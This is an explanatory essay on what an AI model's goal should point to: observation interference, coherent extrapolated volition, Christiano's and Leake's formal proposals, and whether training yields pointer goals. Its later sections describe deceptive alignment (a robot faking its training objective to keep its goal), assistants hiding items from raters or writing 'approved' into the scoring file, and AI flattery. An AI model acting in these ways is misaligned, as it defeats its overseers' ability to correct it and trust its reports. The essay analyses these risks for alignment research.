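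He also considers having the assistant plan as though it could not manipulate her, but the plan would then rest on a false assumption. If Ben and Sally are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, an assistant that treats only Sally as immune will expect them to react differently to the same words, and its plan may fail. Someone also has to decide which influences are manipulative. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant that always gets explicit approval before acting, but builds a rapport with its users because trusting users are easier to help. The users then approve, without coercion, things they would otherwise have refused.

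### Hiding information to help

An assistant can also affect Dana's decisions by controlling what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever do this. They count an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal.

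One of their examples is reassuring. An assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. In contrast, the agent Lang and colleagues described was trained to get good ratings, so it had a reason to hide its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the human responds in the best way.

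If the assistant does have private information, it may hide things to share what it knows. Suppose a user is looking at a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other programs. If all it can do is hide entries, it should hide the incompatible ones. Hiding entries removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell her which versions work, she understands, and telling her has no downside.

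Another reason to interfere is to learn what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only a little about its brand. She must choose between two machines without them. An assistant that will later choose for her can make one look as if it has them and see which she picks. Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if she and the assistant can send each other messages.

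The last case depends on human error. The better of two settings is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives the difference in value. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, a user who reads the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of about 3.86. A user who reads only the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she chooses it 98% of the time, for an average of about 3.93. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. But a real user who read that one setting was slightly better would probably choose it, so the incentive to withhold the manual may come from the assistant's model of her and not from her actual mistakes.

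Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But Dana will rarely know the policy, so if some of her messages are missing from view, she can't easily tell whether the assistant hid junk to help her or hid complaints about its own work.

### When the intention is missing or divided

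Dana may have no view on whether the assistant can answer a condolence letter in her name, because she has never considered it. She may want every client to get an immediate reply but also want to read each reply before it goes out. Her employer may want her to keep messages that she wants to delete. If the assistant treats the first answer it gets as final, it can choose whose wish to serve by choosing whom to ask first, as the child does with its parents.

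Spizzirri argues that conflicts like these can leave the assistant looking for a goal that doesn't exist, because, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, some human values have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one ranks higher or they are exactly equal. In an assistance game, the assistant can be uncertain about which utility function Dana has, but it assumes she has one.

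This is true of the standard game, where every candidate goal comes with a reward function. Suppose Dana can't rank an evening with her children against finishing a pitch, and an extra £10 for the pitch doesn't help her decide. She can't value the two equally, because then the £10 would make her choose the pitch. So no candidate goal in the game describes her. The assistant might think it equally likely that the evening is worth 5 and the pitch 0, or the reverse. Both are then worth 2.5 on average, so the extra £10 makes the assistant favour the pitch.

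The assistant also expects that knowing Dana's preference would raise the result from 2.5 to 5, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to find out. If it keeps asking, Dana may make up an answer to end the conversation. The assistant would record this as a discovery, even though its questions had partly created the preference. Learning her intention is harder to separate from changing it when the intention is less settled.

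But designers can add other kinds of candidate, such as a set of utility functions, where one outcome is better for Dana than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The assistant could then give some probability to sets with one function and some to sets with many, which would let it doubt that Dana has a complete ranking. So Spizzirri's objection applies to the usual list of candidates, not to uncertainty in general.

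Spizzirri considers a similar approach and objects that the assistant must still choose between options that nobody has ranked. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. Asking doesn't scale, and Spizzirri says that an arbitrary choice abandons the claim to be aligned. That is too strong for most decisions about an inbox. If Dana doesn't care which newsletter the assistant archives first, any order is consistent with what she intends. An arbitrary choice is much worse when it permanently sacrifices something that matters to her, and the assistant should leave those choices to her.

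A partial intention may therefore be enough for a bounded task. Suppose every utility function in Dana's set gives at least +5 for answering a client, at most −3 for moving the landlord's letter, and between −1 and +1 for archiving old birthday messages. The assistant knows enough to answer the client and leave the letter where it is. It can ask about the birthday messages or leave them alone. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and mainly worries about autonomous systems that change the world in which people formed their values.

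The same rule can cover several principals if the assistant acts only where they all agree. Dana and her employer both want clients to get answers, so the assistant can write to clients, but it will not delete client mail until Dana and her employer agree on that. Requiring agreement gives each of them a veto, which favours whoever wants things left as they are. It also works less well for larger jobs. If Dana asked the assistant to run her whole business, many of its most important decisions would involve trade-offs that she and the other people affected had never agreed on.

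## Indirect normativity: pointing to what people would want on reflection

When an assistant saves the signed contract in Dana's long thread, it corrects her mistake about a fact. Indirect normativity extends this kind of correction to deeper mistakes, including those about what is worth wanting. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

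### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this approach in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. People in every past century held moral views that now look badly wrong, and ours probably contain mistakes we cannot see. If designers wrote their own views into a very powerful AI, it might make those mistakes permanent. Such an AI would be better than its designers at answering difficult questions, so Bostrom suggests that they describe how to find the right goal and leave the AI to find it.

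He compares several ways to describe the AI's goal. One is to do what humanity would want after reflection, which is Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Another is to do whatever is morally right. Designers then wouldn't have to decide how much people must agree before the AI acts, and the result would be right even if people's wishes stayed bad after reflection. But there may be no moral facts to find, or morality may require more than people are willing to give. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everything, including people, into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure.

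Bostrom also considers a milder instruction, under which the AI takes whichever morally permissible action humanity would prefer on reflection. This helps people only if morality permits more than one action, and the AI still has to understand what "morally permissible" refers to.

### What Yudkowsky proposes to extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

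It is much harder to say what Fred would want the code of an AI to be if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected most of what he now believes. Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how uncertain such an extrapolation is:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B immediately, but he might find a very distant volition incomprehensible.
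- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow is an example.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

The procedure works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by his earlier self after his hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition. The procedure also leaves out any desire that people would not want it to count.

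Yudkowsky warns people against acting on their guesses about what others would want on reflection. People extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in others' lives "for their own good", so a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should get to decide. By this standard, Dana's assistant can safely save the contract, because she would agree as soon as she saw it, but it should not resign from her job on her behalf on the basis of a prediction that she would want to leave after ten years of reflection.

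### When extrapolated wishes conflict

Yudkowsky gives more weight to strong and consistent wishes, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it now. If the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI must not guess, and should instead leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

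Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect reflection to reduce conflict. Some disagreements rest on factual errors, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. People who wish everyone well also want compatible things, unlike the two sides of a feud. But he admits that 80% of extrapolated people might be selfish and vote to exclude the rest, and under his proposal they could succeed.

Yudkowsky considers a safeguard he calls a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the AI but not adjust it. The judge would have to decide by present-day standards, though. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have rejected the America of 2000.

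Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky revised part of it because he had decided that his rules about agreement belonged mostly to a society people might choose to live in, not to the starting procedure. The starting procedure is mainly for working out what people would want to replace it with. If every replacement required a compromise, the programmers' early mistakes would be hard to remove.

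### Christiano's person in a mathematical world

Yudkowsky described the result he wanted but did not define the procedure. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the goal precise. He didn't consider the result an adequate solution. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* sets out the main steps:

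1. Collect brain scans of one person. Define H as the mathematical model of that person's brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the scans.
2. Define T, an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. The mathematical definition of a suitable programming language is enough.
3. Let H use T. She can create a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, and they can study what the AI should do for as long as they like.
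4. Let U be the number they finally output. The AI takes the action a that gives the highest expected value of U:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a], \qquad U = \mathrm{output}(H, T)$$

Nobody has to run this calculation. The AI only has to form reasonable beliefs about its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining a number as "how many primes there are below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is an exact definition even though the number would be very hard to compute.

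U can depend on how the AI acts, even though mathematics has already fixed its value. The people in the calculation can use T to simulate the AI, and then output a high number if it behaves well and a low one if it doesn't. An AI that understood this would expect torturing people to lower U, even if it had no idea what U was.

In this scheme H picks out the AI's goal, and it could pick out the wrong one. If the person being modelled is Dana, many models could explain a week of her brain scans and still behave differently after a century with an unlimited computer. This is the same problem as the button and the lamp, with brain scans in place of training behaviour. The modeller's simplifications can also affect what H picks out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* observes that people are less charitable when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the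 capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others.

A perfect model of Dana could still give a bad answer. Commenters suggest she might go mad, enjoy herself forever instead of working, or tell the AI to serve the simulated people rather than the real ones. Christiano adds that someone who realised she was in a hypothetical world might change her mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

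The AI may also be unable to tell what the definition implies. One commenter imagines replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data, plus an instruction to search for data that match it. The definition still picks out the same U. People who know where the code came from can tell that torture would probably lower U, but the AI cannot work this out from the definition alone. Christiano replies that the AI could borrow people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter doubts that it would know what to ask, or that people could formally explain a word like "torture" to it. Others in the discussion point out that the AI might meanwhile use up the world's resources trying to compute U.

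### Judging actions instead of worlds

Christiano also proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. His essay *Indirect decision theory* contrasts two functions:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge world } w \text{ after idealised reflection}$$

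$$U'(a) = \text{how good I would judge action } a \text{ after idealised reflection}$$

Christiano argues that U′ may be easier to define. Possible worlds are vast, and someone who thought long enough to judge them might become a very different person, while actions are "close to home". The person reflecting also needs to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI cannot foresee will not affect its choice. Dana would only have to judge a proposal to delete one thread, with enough help to understand what is in it, rather than say what the best possible life looks like.

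The designer still has to specify how much reflection and help she gets. If she gets too little, the assistant can win her approval for an action she has misunderstood. If she gets a great deal, her judgement depends on the same hypothetical environment as in Christiano's earlier proposal and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Leake's question and answer files

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, refers to a person through data instead of through a model of the person's brain. The person receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a fixed period, and saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. One answer can set the next question, so many short periods could add up to long reflection. *the QACI alignment plan* lists posts on using QACI to implement coherent extrapolated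 volition.

The AI must find the question file in a mathematical description of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, so that other data can replace the piece. Most of these splits would return garbage in other worlds. The hope is that splits that work for both the question and the answer will succeed often enough to outweigh the garbage. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give a full mathematical version that they believe has most of the critical details.

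Splits that don't work do little harm if their answers are random. If the splits that work have 2% of the weight and the other 98% is spread evenly over a million different answers, the true answer has by far the most weight. But if 3% of the weight went to splits that all find an old backup of the answer file, the AI would follow the backup. Even the right file contains only what this person would write in a limited time, including her mistakes.

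### Is the procedure simpler than the values?

The main argument for all these proposals is that a procedure that leads to the right values may be much simpler to specify than the values themselves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a utility function that is a sum of hundreds of parts:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Suppose human values have 245 parts. If designers gave an AI ten moral principles, these would capture at most ten of the parts, and probably not exactly. The AI could then sacrifice the other 235 whenever this helped with the ten. A procedure that consults human minds can include all 245 without anyone listing them, because the information is already in people's heads.

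This is a good argument against writing a list of values, but weaker evidence that anyone can write the procedure. Nobody knows how to turn "had grown up farther together" into a program. Yudkowsky himself thinks that writing the extrapolation by ordinary programming is hopeless, and that programmers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. Christiano's definition is more precise, but it needs detailed brain data and a carefully designed environment.

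Many wrong procedures are simple too. Yudkowsky jokes that a program could be called "volition-extrapolating" even if it imagined Fred as a potted plant and interpreted the waving of his leaves. A more serious example is "what Dana would want after ten years with a persuasive salesman", which is about as short as "what Dana would want after ten years of reflection".

Another advantage of an indirect goal is that it can correct assumptions in its own design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that most alignment methods assume a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. Christiano's AI also maximises a number, and one commenter doubts that a single number can express everything that matters. If the people in the calculation agreed with the commenter, they could give the AI a high number for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

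### The regress objection

Before reflection begins, someone has to choose which people will reflect, what state they start in, what counts as an improvement and when to stop. These choices are value judgements, so critics argue that indirect normativity only moves the problem of specifying values into the design of the reflection process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that Christiano's proposal replaces a question about right and wrong with a question about how long to run a simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but have hardly any intuitions about simulation length.

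The outcome can depend heavily on whose wishes are counted. Yudkowsky starts with every human now alive and lets the majority decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees have no say in whether they count. He prefers one collective procedure to a separate one for each person because a collective could later choose to split up, while separate individuals could never revise the rules between them. He also worries that a baby's own mind contains no wish to become an adult. A libertarian could answer that no majority should have this power over anyone, even temporarily. Yudkowsky says that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and he doesn't claim to be neutral.

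His answer to the regress is to let the procedure revise itself. People can't find out what wisdom is by asking what they would think if they were wiser, because the question relies on the word it is supposed to define. But they can ask what they would call wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those improved selves the same question, and continue until the answer stops changing. If F(p) is the procedure that people would recommend after reflecting under procedure p, they stop at a procedure p* that recommends itself:

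$$F(p^*) = p^*$$

There may be more than one such endpoint. Suppose a procedure gives animals' interests a weight x between 0 and 1, and people who reflect under it recommend changing the weight to 3x² − 2x³. A starting weight of 0.45 changes to about 0.43, then 0.39, and approaches 0, while a starting weight of 0.55 approaches 1. The formula is invented, but it shows how a small difference at the start can decide the result, even though people at either endpoint would recommend no further change.

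Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, and says he would not mind as long as each was a nice place to live. But someone has to judge which endpoints are nice, and people who reach different ones may disagree.

The regress objection shows that designers cannot avoid moral choices by leaving them to a procedure. It is not a reason to prefer fixed goals, though, because writing a list of values requires a value judgement about every item.

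### Would reasonable variants agree?

The regress matters little where all reasonable procedures give the same answer. Whether Dana reflects for an hour or a year, alone or with friends, she will want to keep the contract. It is much less clear that the procedures would agree about how much animals matter or what people should do with the distant future. Nobody has run such an extrapolation, so there is no direct evidence. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the possibility that people could find the right values from any starting point, but says this is too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on.

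A designer could try several variants and see whether they agree. Yudkowsky would allow a small search of this kind, varying how far to extrapolate and trying one alternative order of steps. If neither order gives a coherent answer, the AI should conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense. He would limit programmers to about three attempts so that they can't keep trying until they get the answer they already wanted.

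Even complete agreement among the variants might not show that their answer was right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. If these arguments are correct, every procedure that starts from human minds may inherit the same errors, and the variants could agree for that reason. Dale and Saad point out that telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not escape the most sweeping debunking argument, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement.

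They call such arguments extremely controversial and the sweeping versions arguably the least plausible, and they don't claim that the argument succeeds. Narrower versions also matter for extrapolation. Some philosophers argue that evolution explains away our egoism but not impartial benevolence, and others that it explains away our preference for our own species. People who accepted these arguments while reflecting could reach very different values from people who heard them and were not convinced.

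The threat is smaller if moral truth depends on human attitudes. On one such view, constructivism, the right values are whatever a suitable procedure would derive from people's actual attitudes. Evolution could not then have led people away from moral truth, because if they had evolved differently, the moral truths would have been different too. But the choice of procedure matters even more on this view, since it determines what is right. And if some values have no common measure, as Spizzirri argued in 2026, reflection may never produce a complete ranking.

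Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which different moral views share influence over the AI. This reduces the damage if any one view is wrong, though someone still has to decide how much influence each view gets. They also argue that the right target can depend on what the AI can affect. A personal assistant that can affect only its user may be fine following her preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Dana's assistant can therefore limit itself to corrections she would accept as soon as she saw the facts. A much more powerful AI would face questions on which reasonable procedures may give different answers, so its designers' choice of procedure could decide the outcome for everyone.

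## Whether training would produce a pointer goal, and aimed at what

Assistance games and Christiano's and Leake's schemes all need a designer to specify whose wishes count and how to interpret them. Developers can't write that specification into a neural network. If Dana's assistant is a neural network, training has to produce the pointer, and it also determines what the pointer points to.

### Three ways to keep scoring well

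Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that has its own goal and trains for a long time on many different tasks. To keep scoring well, it needs more and more information about what the developers score it on (the training objective). That information can end up in different places.

One possibility is internalisation, where training adjusts the goal itself until it matches the training objective. The assistant would then have a fixed goal, with everything that earns a good score built in.

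In what Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment, information about the training objective goes into the network's model of the world, and training changes the network's goal to point to that information. This is a learned pointer goal. The name is confusing because a system aligned in this way won't necessarily let people correct it or shut it down.

In deceptive alignment, the network has the same information in its model of the world but keeps some other goal, and it scores well only to protect that goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot runs five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its goal survives, and it can reach B in the other three runs.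 This strategy makes sense only for a system that cares about what happens after the current run, knows what its training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues caution that the learned pointer refers to the training objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions". Suppose contractors rate Dana's assistant by looking at screenshots of her inbox. A perfect pointer to the training objective would then point to those ratings, including the ones Dana would disagree with.

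Evan Hubinger later refined the idea in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*. He distinguishes corrigible robust alignment, where the pointer keeps picking out the training objective in new situations, from corrigible pseudo-alignment, where it picks out a proxy. For example, the assistant might aim at whatever makes people write "thank you", which goes together with good ratings until a user thanks it for bad work.

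This distinction compares the pointer with the training objective. Wherever the raters misjudge what Dana wants, an assistant that aims at her intentions scores worse than one that aims at the ratings, so by Hubinger's standard it has the wrong goal. Developers who want a pointer to her intentions must either make the ratings match those intentions very closely or hope that training fails to instill its own objective and happens to produce that pointer instead.

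It is also unclear what "points to" means inside a network. A commenter on Hubinger's post asks whether a model made of 10 billion bits could have internalised its objective if flipping a particular 100 of them would make it pursue something very different just as capably. Counting bits doesn't seem to settle this, and a more useful test is to change what the system believes. If the assistant learns that Dana enjoys her newsletters after all, and starts protecting them without retraining, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about her wishes. This would rule out a built-in goal of deleting newsletters, but a deceptive assistant that expected Dana to grade it would make the same change.

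### Jesus, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains the three outcomes with a comparison he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows the Bible exactly because he fears going to hell. God cannot tell them apart by watching what they do.

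Luther has the pointer goal. He doesn't need to be born knowing what God wants, but he depends on having the right book, and he would follow any misprint in his copy.

Hubinger assumes training is varied enough that only a system that fully understands the objective can score perfectly. He asks which of the three is easiest for training to reach, starting from a network with rough proxies and a growing knowledge of the world. To produce a Jesus, training would have to perfect the proxies before the network learned how its own training worked. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely, because early in training a network improves more by learning about the world than by refining proxies that already work fairly well.

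Hubinger considers a Luther more likely. At some point the network's model of the world contains a better description of the objective than its proxies do, so replacing the proxies with a pointer to that description raises its score. But the pointer has to be accurate. Hubinger compares the network to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The duckling doesn't need a built-in picture of its mother, but if it sees a person first, it follows the person, even after it learns what a mother is. Similarly, an assistant might point at whatever a certain computer contains, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says.

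Each correction to the pointer also raises the training score by less than the one before. Suppose the assistant serves "the person at the keyboard", and that person is Dana in 999 of 1,000 training sessions. If each session is scored from 0 to 1, replacing that pointer with "Dana" raises the average score by at most 0.001, so training puts little pressure on the assistant to make that change. But the assistant would still serve anyone else at the keyboard, which could matter a great deal to Dana if that person is a thief.

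Hubinger thinks a Pascal is the easiest to reach, because training only has to turn one of the network's existing proxies into a long-term goal. The network's ordinary planning then leads it to play along, and it immediately uses everything it knows about what its training rewards. If Pascal learned that his Bible had a misprint and that God would judge him by the correct text, he would switch to the correct text at once, while a Luther who cared only about his own copy would not.

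The result is similar if training finds the simplest network that fits the data, regardless of the path it takes. There is only one Jesus, because he must have exactly God's values. There are several Luthers, because different books and different ways of reading them can lead to the same actions, and a great many Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. A preference for fast computation counts against Pascal, who has to work out each time that obedience serves his own ends. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a pointer to take somewhat longer to use than a built-in goal, because the system has to find out what the pointer refers to.

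Nobody has measured the lengths of these paths, and Hubinger says the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood. The comparison also assumes that a network can easily acquire a goal about the distant future, which critics of the argument deny.

### What the network learns first

The critics argue that there may be no gradual route to a Pascal, a deceptive network. Deception needs both a long-term goal and an awareness of being in training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that improve the score immediately, not changes that would help only later. If a network cares only about its current task, becoming slightly more aware of its training gives it no reason to deceive. If it knows nothing about its training, caring slightly more about the future doesn't give it one either.

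Language models learn concepts such as following someone's directions from pretraining on human writing, before developers start to reward them for being useful. Developers can also tell a model in words what they want. If the model becomes goal-directed only once this reward training begins, aiming at a concept it already has is easier than building and maintaining a separate proxy.

The concept doesn't have to be perfect at first. Suppose the assistant's goal is its own best idea of what its trainers want, and this idea is slightly wrong. The assistant doesn't know that its idea differs from what they want, so it has no other goal to protect. When the error lowers its score, training can correct the idea. If the assistant wanted paperclips instead, it could learn more about its trainers' wishes without ever coming to share them.

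Hubinger and these critics agree that the network probably understands the objective before its proxy goals match it perfectly. They disagree about whether it will acquire long-term goals before training connects that understanding to its goals. The critics expect developers to start with short tasks and then move to long ones, which would leave time for the connection to form. This is plausible for an assistant that begins as a language model, but less so for a system that learns to act in the world from the start.

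But even if the critics are right, their argument favours a pointer goal (Luther) over deception (Pascal) without showing what the goal would point at. A model that has read most of the internet knows about ratings and test scores as well as wishes. If contractors reliably give high marks to flattery, the best account of what training rewards includes flattery, and a model that understood this early might aim at the ratings. An early concept can also develop in the wrong direction. The assistant might begin with a vague idea of "what the user wants" and refine it into "what the user asks for", which would earn the same score as long as the training users asked for what they wanted.

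### Four things the pointer could pick out

Suppose Dana helps train her assistant in practice inboxes. She types "delete every newsletter". After the assistant acts, a rater who knows only this instruction looks at a screenshot of the inbox and approves or rejects the result. A program saves the verdict in a file, which the training algorithm reads. In these inboxes, Dana wants every newsletter gone, the assistant can delete all of them, the screenshot shows every message, and the assistant can't access the file.

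Now suppose a real inbox differs in three ways. One newsletter contains an invoice, and Dana has put a note in her calendar to pay it. Her employer has locked another newsletter so nobody can delete it. The assistant can also write to the file of verdicts, which the developers still use to score it.

| The pointer picks out | In training | In the unusual inbox |
|---|---|---|
| What Dana intends | Deletes every newsletter, because she wants them gone | Keeps the invoice, deletes what it can of the rest, and tells her about the locked one |
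| What her words say | Deletes every newsletter, because she said so | Deletes everything it can, including the invoice, and tells her about the locked one |
| What a rater would approve | Deletes every newsletter, because the screenshot will look right | Deletes everything it can, including the invoice, and hides the locked one in a folder that the screenshot doesn't show |
| What the scoring program records | Deletes every newsletter, because the file will then say "approved" | Writes "approved" in the file, whatever it does with the inbox |

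All four assistants have pointer goals and must find out what those goals require. The one that aims at approval may study the rater as carefully as the first studies Dana. So an assistant can seek information, ask questions and adapt to a new user and still have the wrong pointer.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorts the possible goals of a much more capable system, Agent-3. This imagined AI from the *AI 2027* scenario does the work of research engineers inside the company that built it. Its developers have written a specification of how it should behave, which other AI systems use to grade it. Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can do so at once, so the estimates add up to more than 100%.

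| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | His two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% and 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% and 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% and 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% and 20% |
| Proxies, including things useful for many goals, such as resources | 50% | 80% and 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas from science fiction | 50% | 90% and 50% |

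These estimates are guesses by people who call themselves extremely uncertain, and those for reward differ by a factor of ten. The category of unintended versions is useful because it covers assistants whose goals are nearly right. For example, Agent-3 might learn "always be honest" loosely enough to allow misleading statements that are literally true, because that reading helps it finish tasks and please its graders. Its goal would still refer to honesty, but to a more convenient kind than its developers intended.

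The three forecasters also gave at least 80% to what Kokotajlo calls if-else compromises, where a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal in others. An assistant might serve what Dana intends when it is chatting with her, but try to maximize its score when a task looks like one of its training exercises. It would then have a different pointer in each setting.

### The diamond in the vault

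The hardest targets to separate are what Dana intends and what a rater would approve, because the rater's approval is used in training as evidence of what Dana intends. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same difficulty for facts rather than intentions in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer.

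Training could produce two kinds of reporter. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe, and outputs that. The two give identical answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. But if people make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

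Taking the correct answers from someone who knows more than the person watching is only a partial remedy. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator secretly exploits flaw 9 and then tells the trainers what happened. An observer who thought only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 would have missed it, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, still answers correctly. It will fail later, when the AI uses a trick based on physics that no human knows.

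Christiano and colleagues then suppose that trustworthy AI assistants teach people more physics. This moves the boundary outward, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training it did. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn that reward too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video. If the original simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this version is too.

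The vault example does not show that training usually produces a simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Dana's case is harder than the vault in one way, because some of her intentions may not be settled yet, whereas the diamond is either in the vault or not.

### How strong the case for intent is

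Several arguments for a pointer to intent also support pointers in general. One is that a pointer to intent has a short description, but a pointer to the ratings can be short too. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive system shares this advantage, because while it is running it can also look up what training rewards. Pretraining helps with all of these goals too.

The case for a rival pointer rests on the order of steps in training. Dana's intention affects her words, her words affect the rater's judgement, and the program records that judgement as a score before the algorithm changes the network. Whenever two of these disagree, the later one decides what training rewards. Kokotajlo argues that the specification affects training more directly than the developers' intentions do, because the systems that grade Agent-3 actually read it. By the same reasoning, the score has an even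 more direct effect. Kokotajlo adds that intentions are less well defined than the specification, since hundreds of employees may work on the project and want different things.

Something can be close to the updates without becoming the goal. Kokotajlo notes that most people don't devote their lives to triggering their own brain's reward system, and the nearest examples he can find are drug addicts and people who care only about their own happiness. Conflicts between the score and the specification might also be too rare in training to have much effect. Hubinger doubts that a network would care literally about the reward signal, which could be a mathematical function or a value in some transistors. He expects the simplest pointers to refer to more familiar parts of the network's world, such as people. This is a reason to worry less about the network aiming at the scoring program, but not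 about it aiming at the raters, since they are people.

A rough calculation shows how much rater errors could matter. Suppose training works as if it chose at random among the goals that fit its data, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's chances. Let *k* be the number of bits by which "what Dana intends" is shorter than "what a rater would approve", and let *m* be the number of training cases where the rater makes a mistake that the assistant could have predicted. Let δ be the chance the learner allows for a verdict that doesn't fit its goal. Then

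$$\frac{P(\text{intent})}{P(\text{approval})} = 2^k\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^m$$

With *k* = 10, the odds initially favour intent over approval by 1,024 to 1. If δ is 0.01, each mistake divides those odds by 99, so after two mistakes they favour approval by nearly 10 to 1. Random slips don't shift the odds this way, because an assistant that aims at approval can't predict them either.

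The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether *k* is even positive. Real training only partly resembles such a draw. Hubinger's talk cites some experiments where gradient descent found solutions about as often as random sampling would, and others where networks trained on the same data behaved quite differently afterwards. Still, the calculation suggests that a modest number of systematic errors could outweigh an advantage in simplicity, and such errors are common wherever raters see only part of the result.

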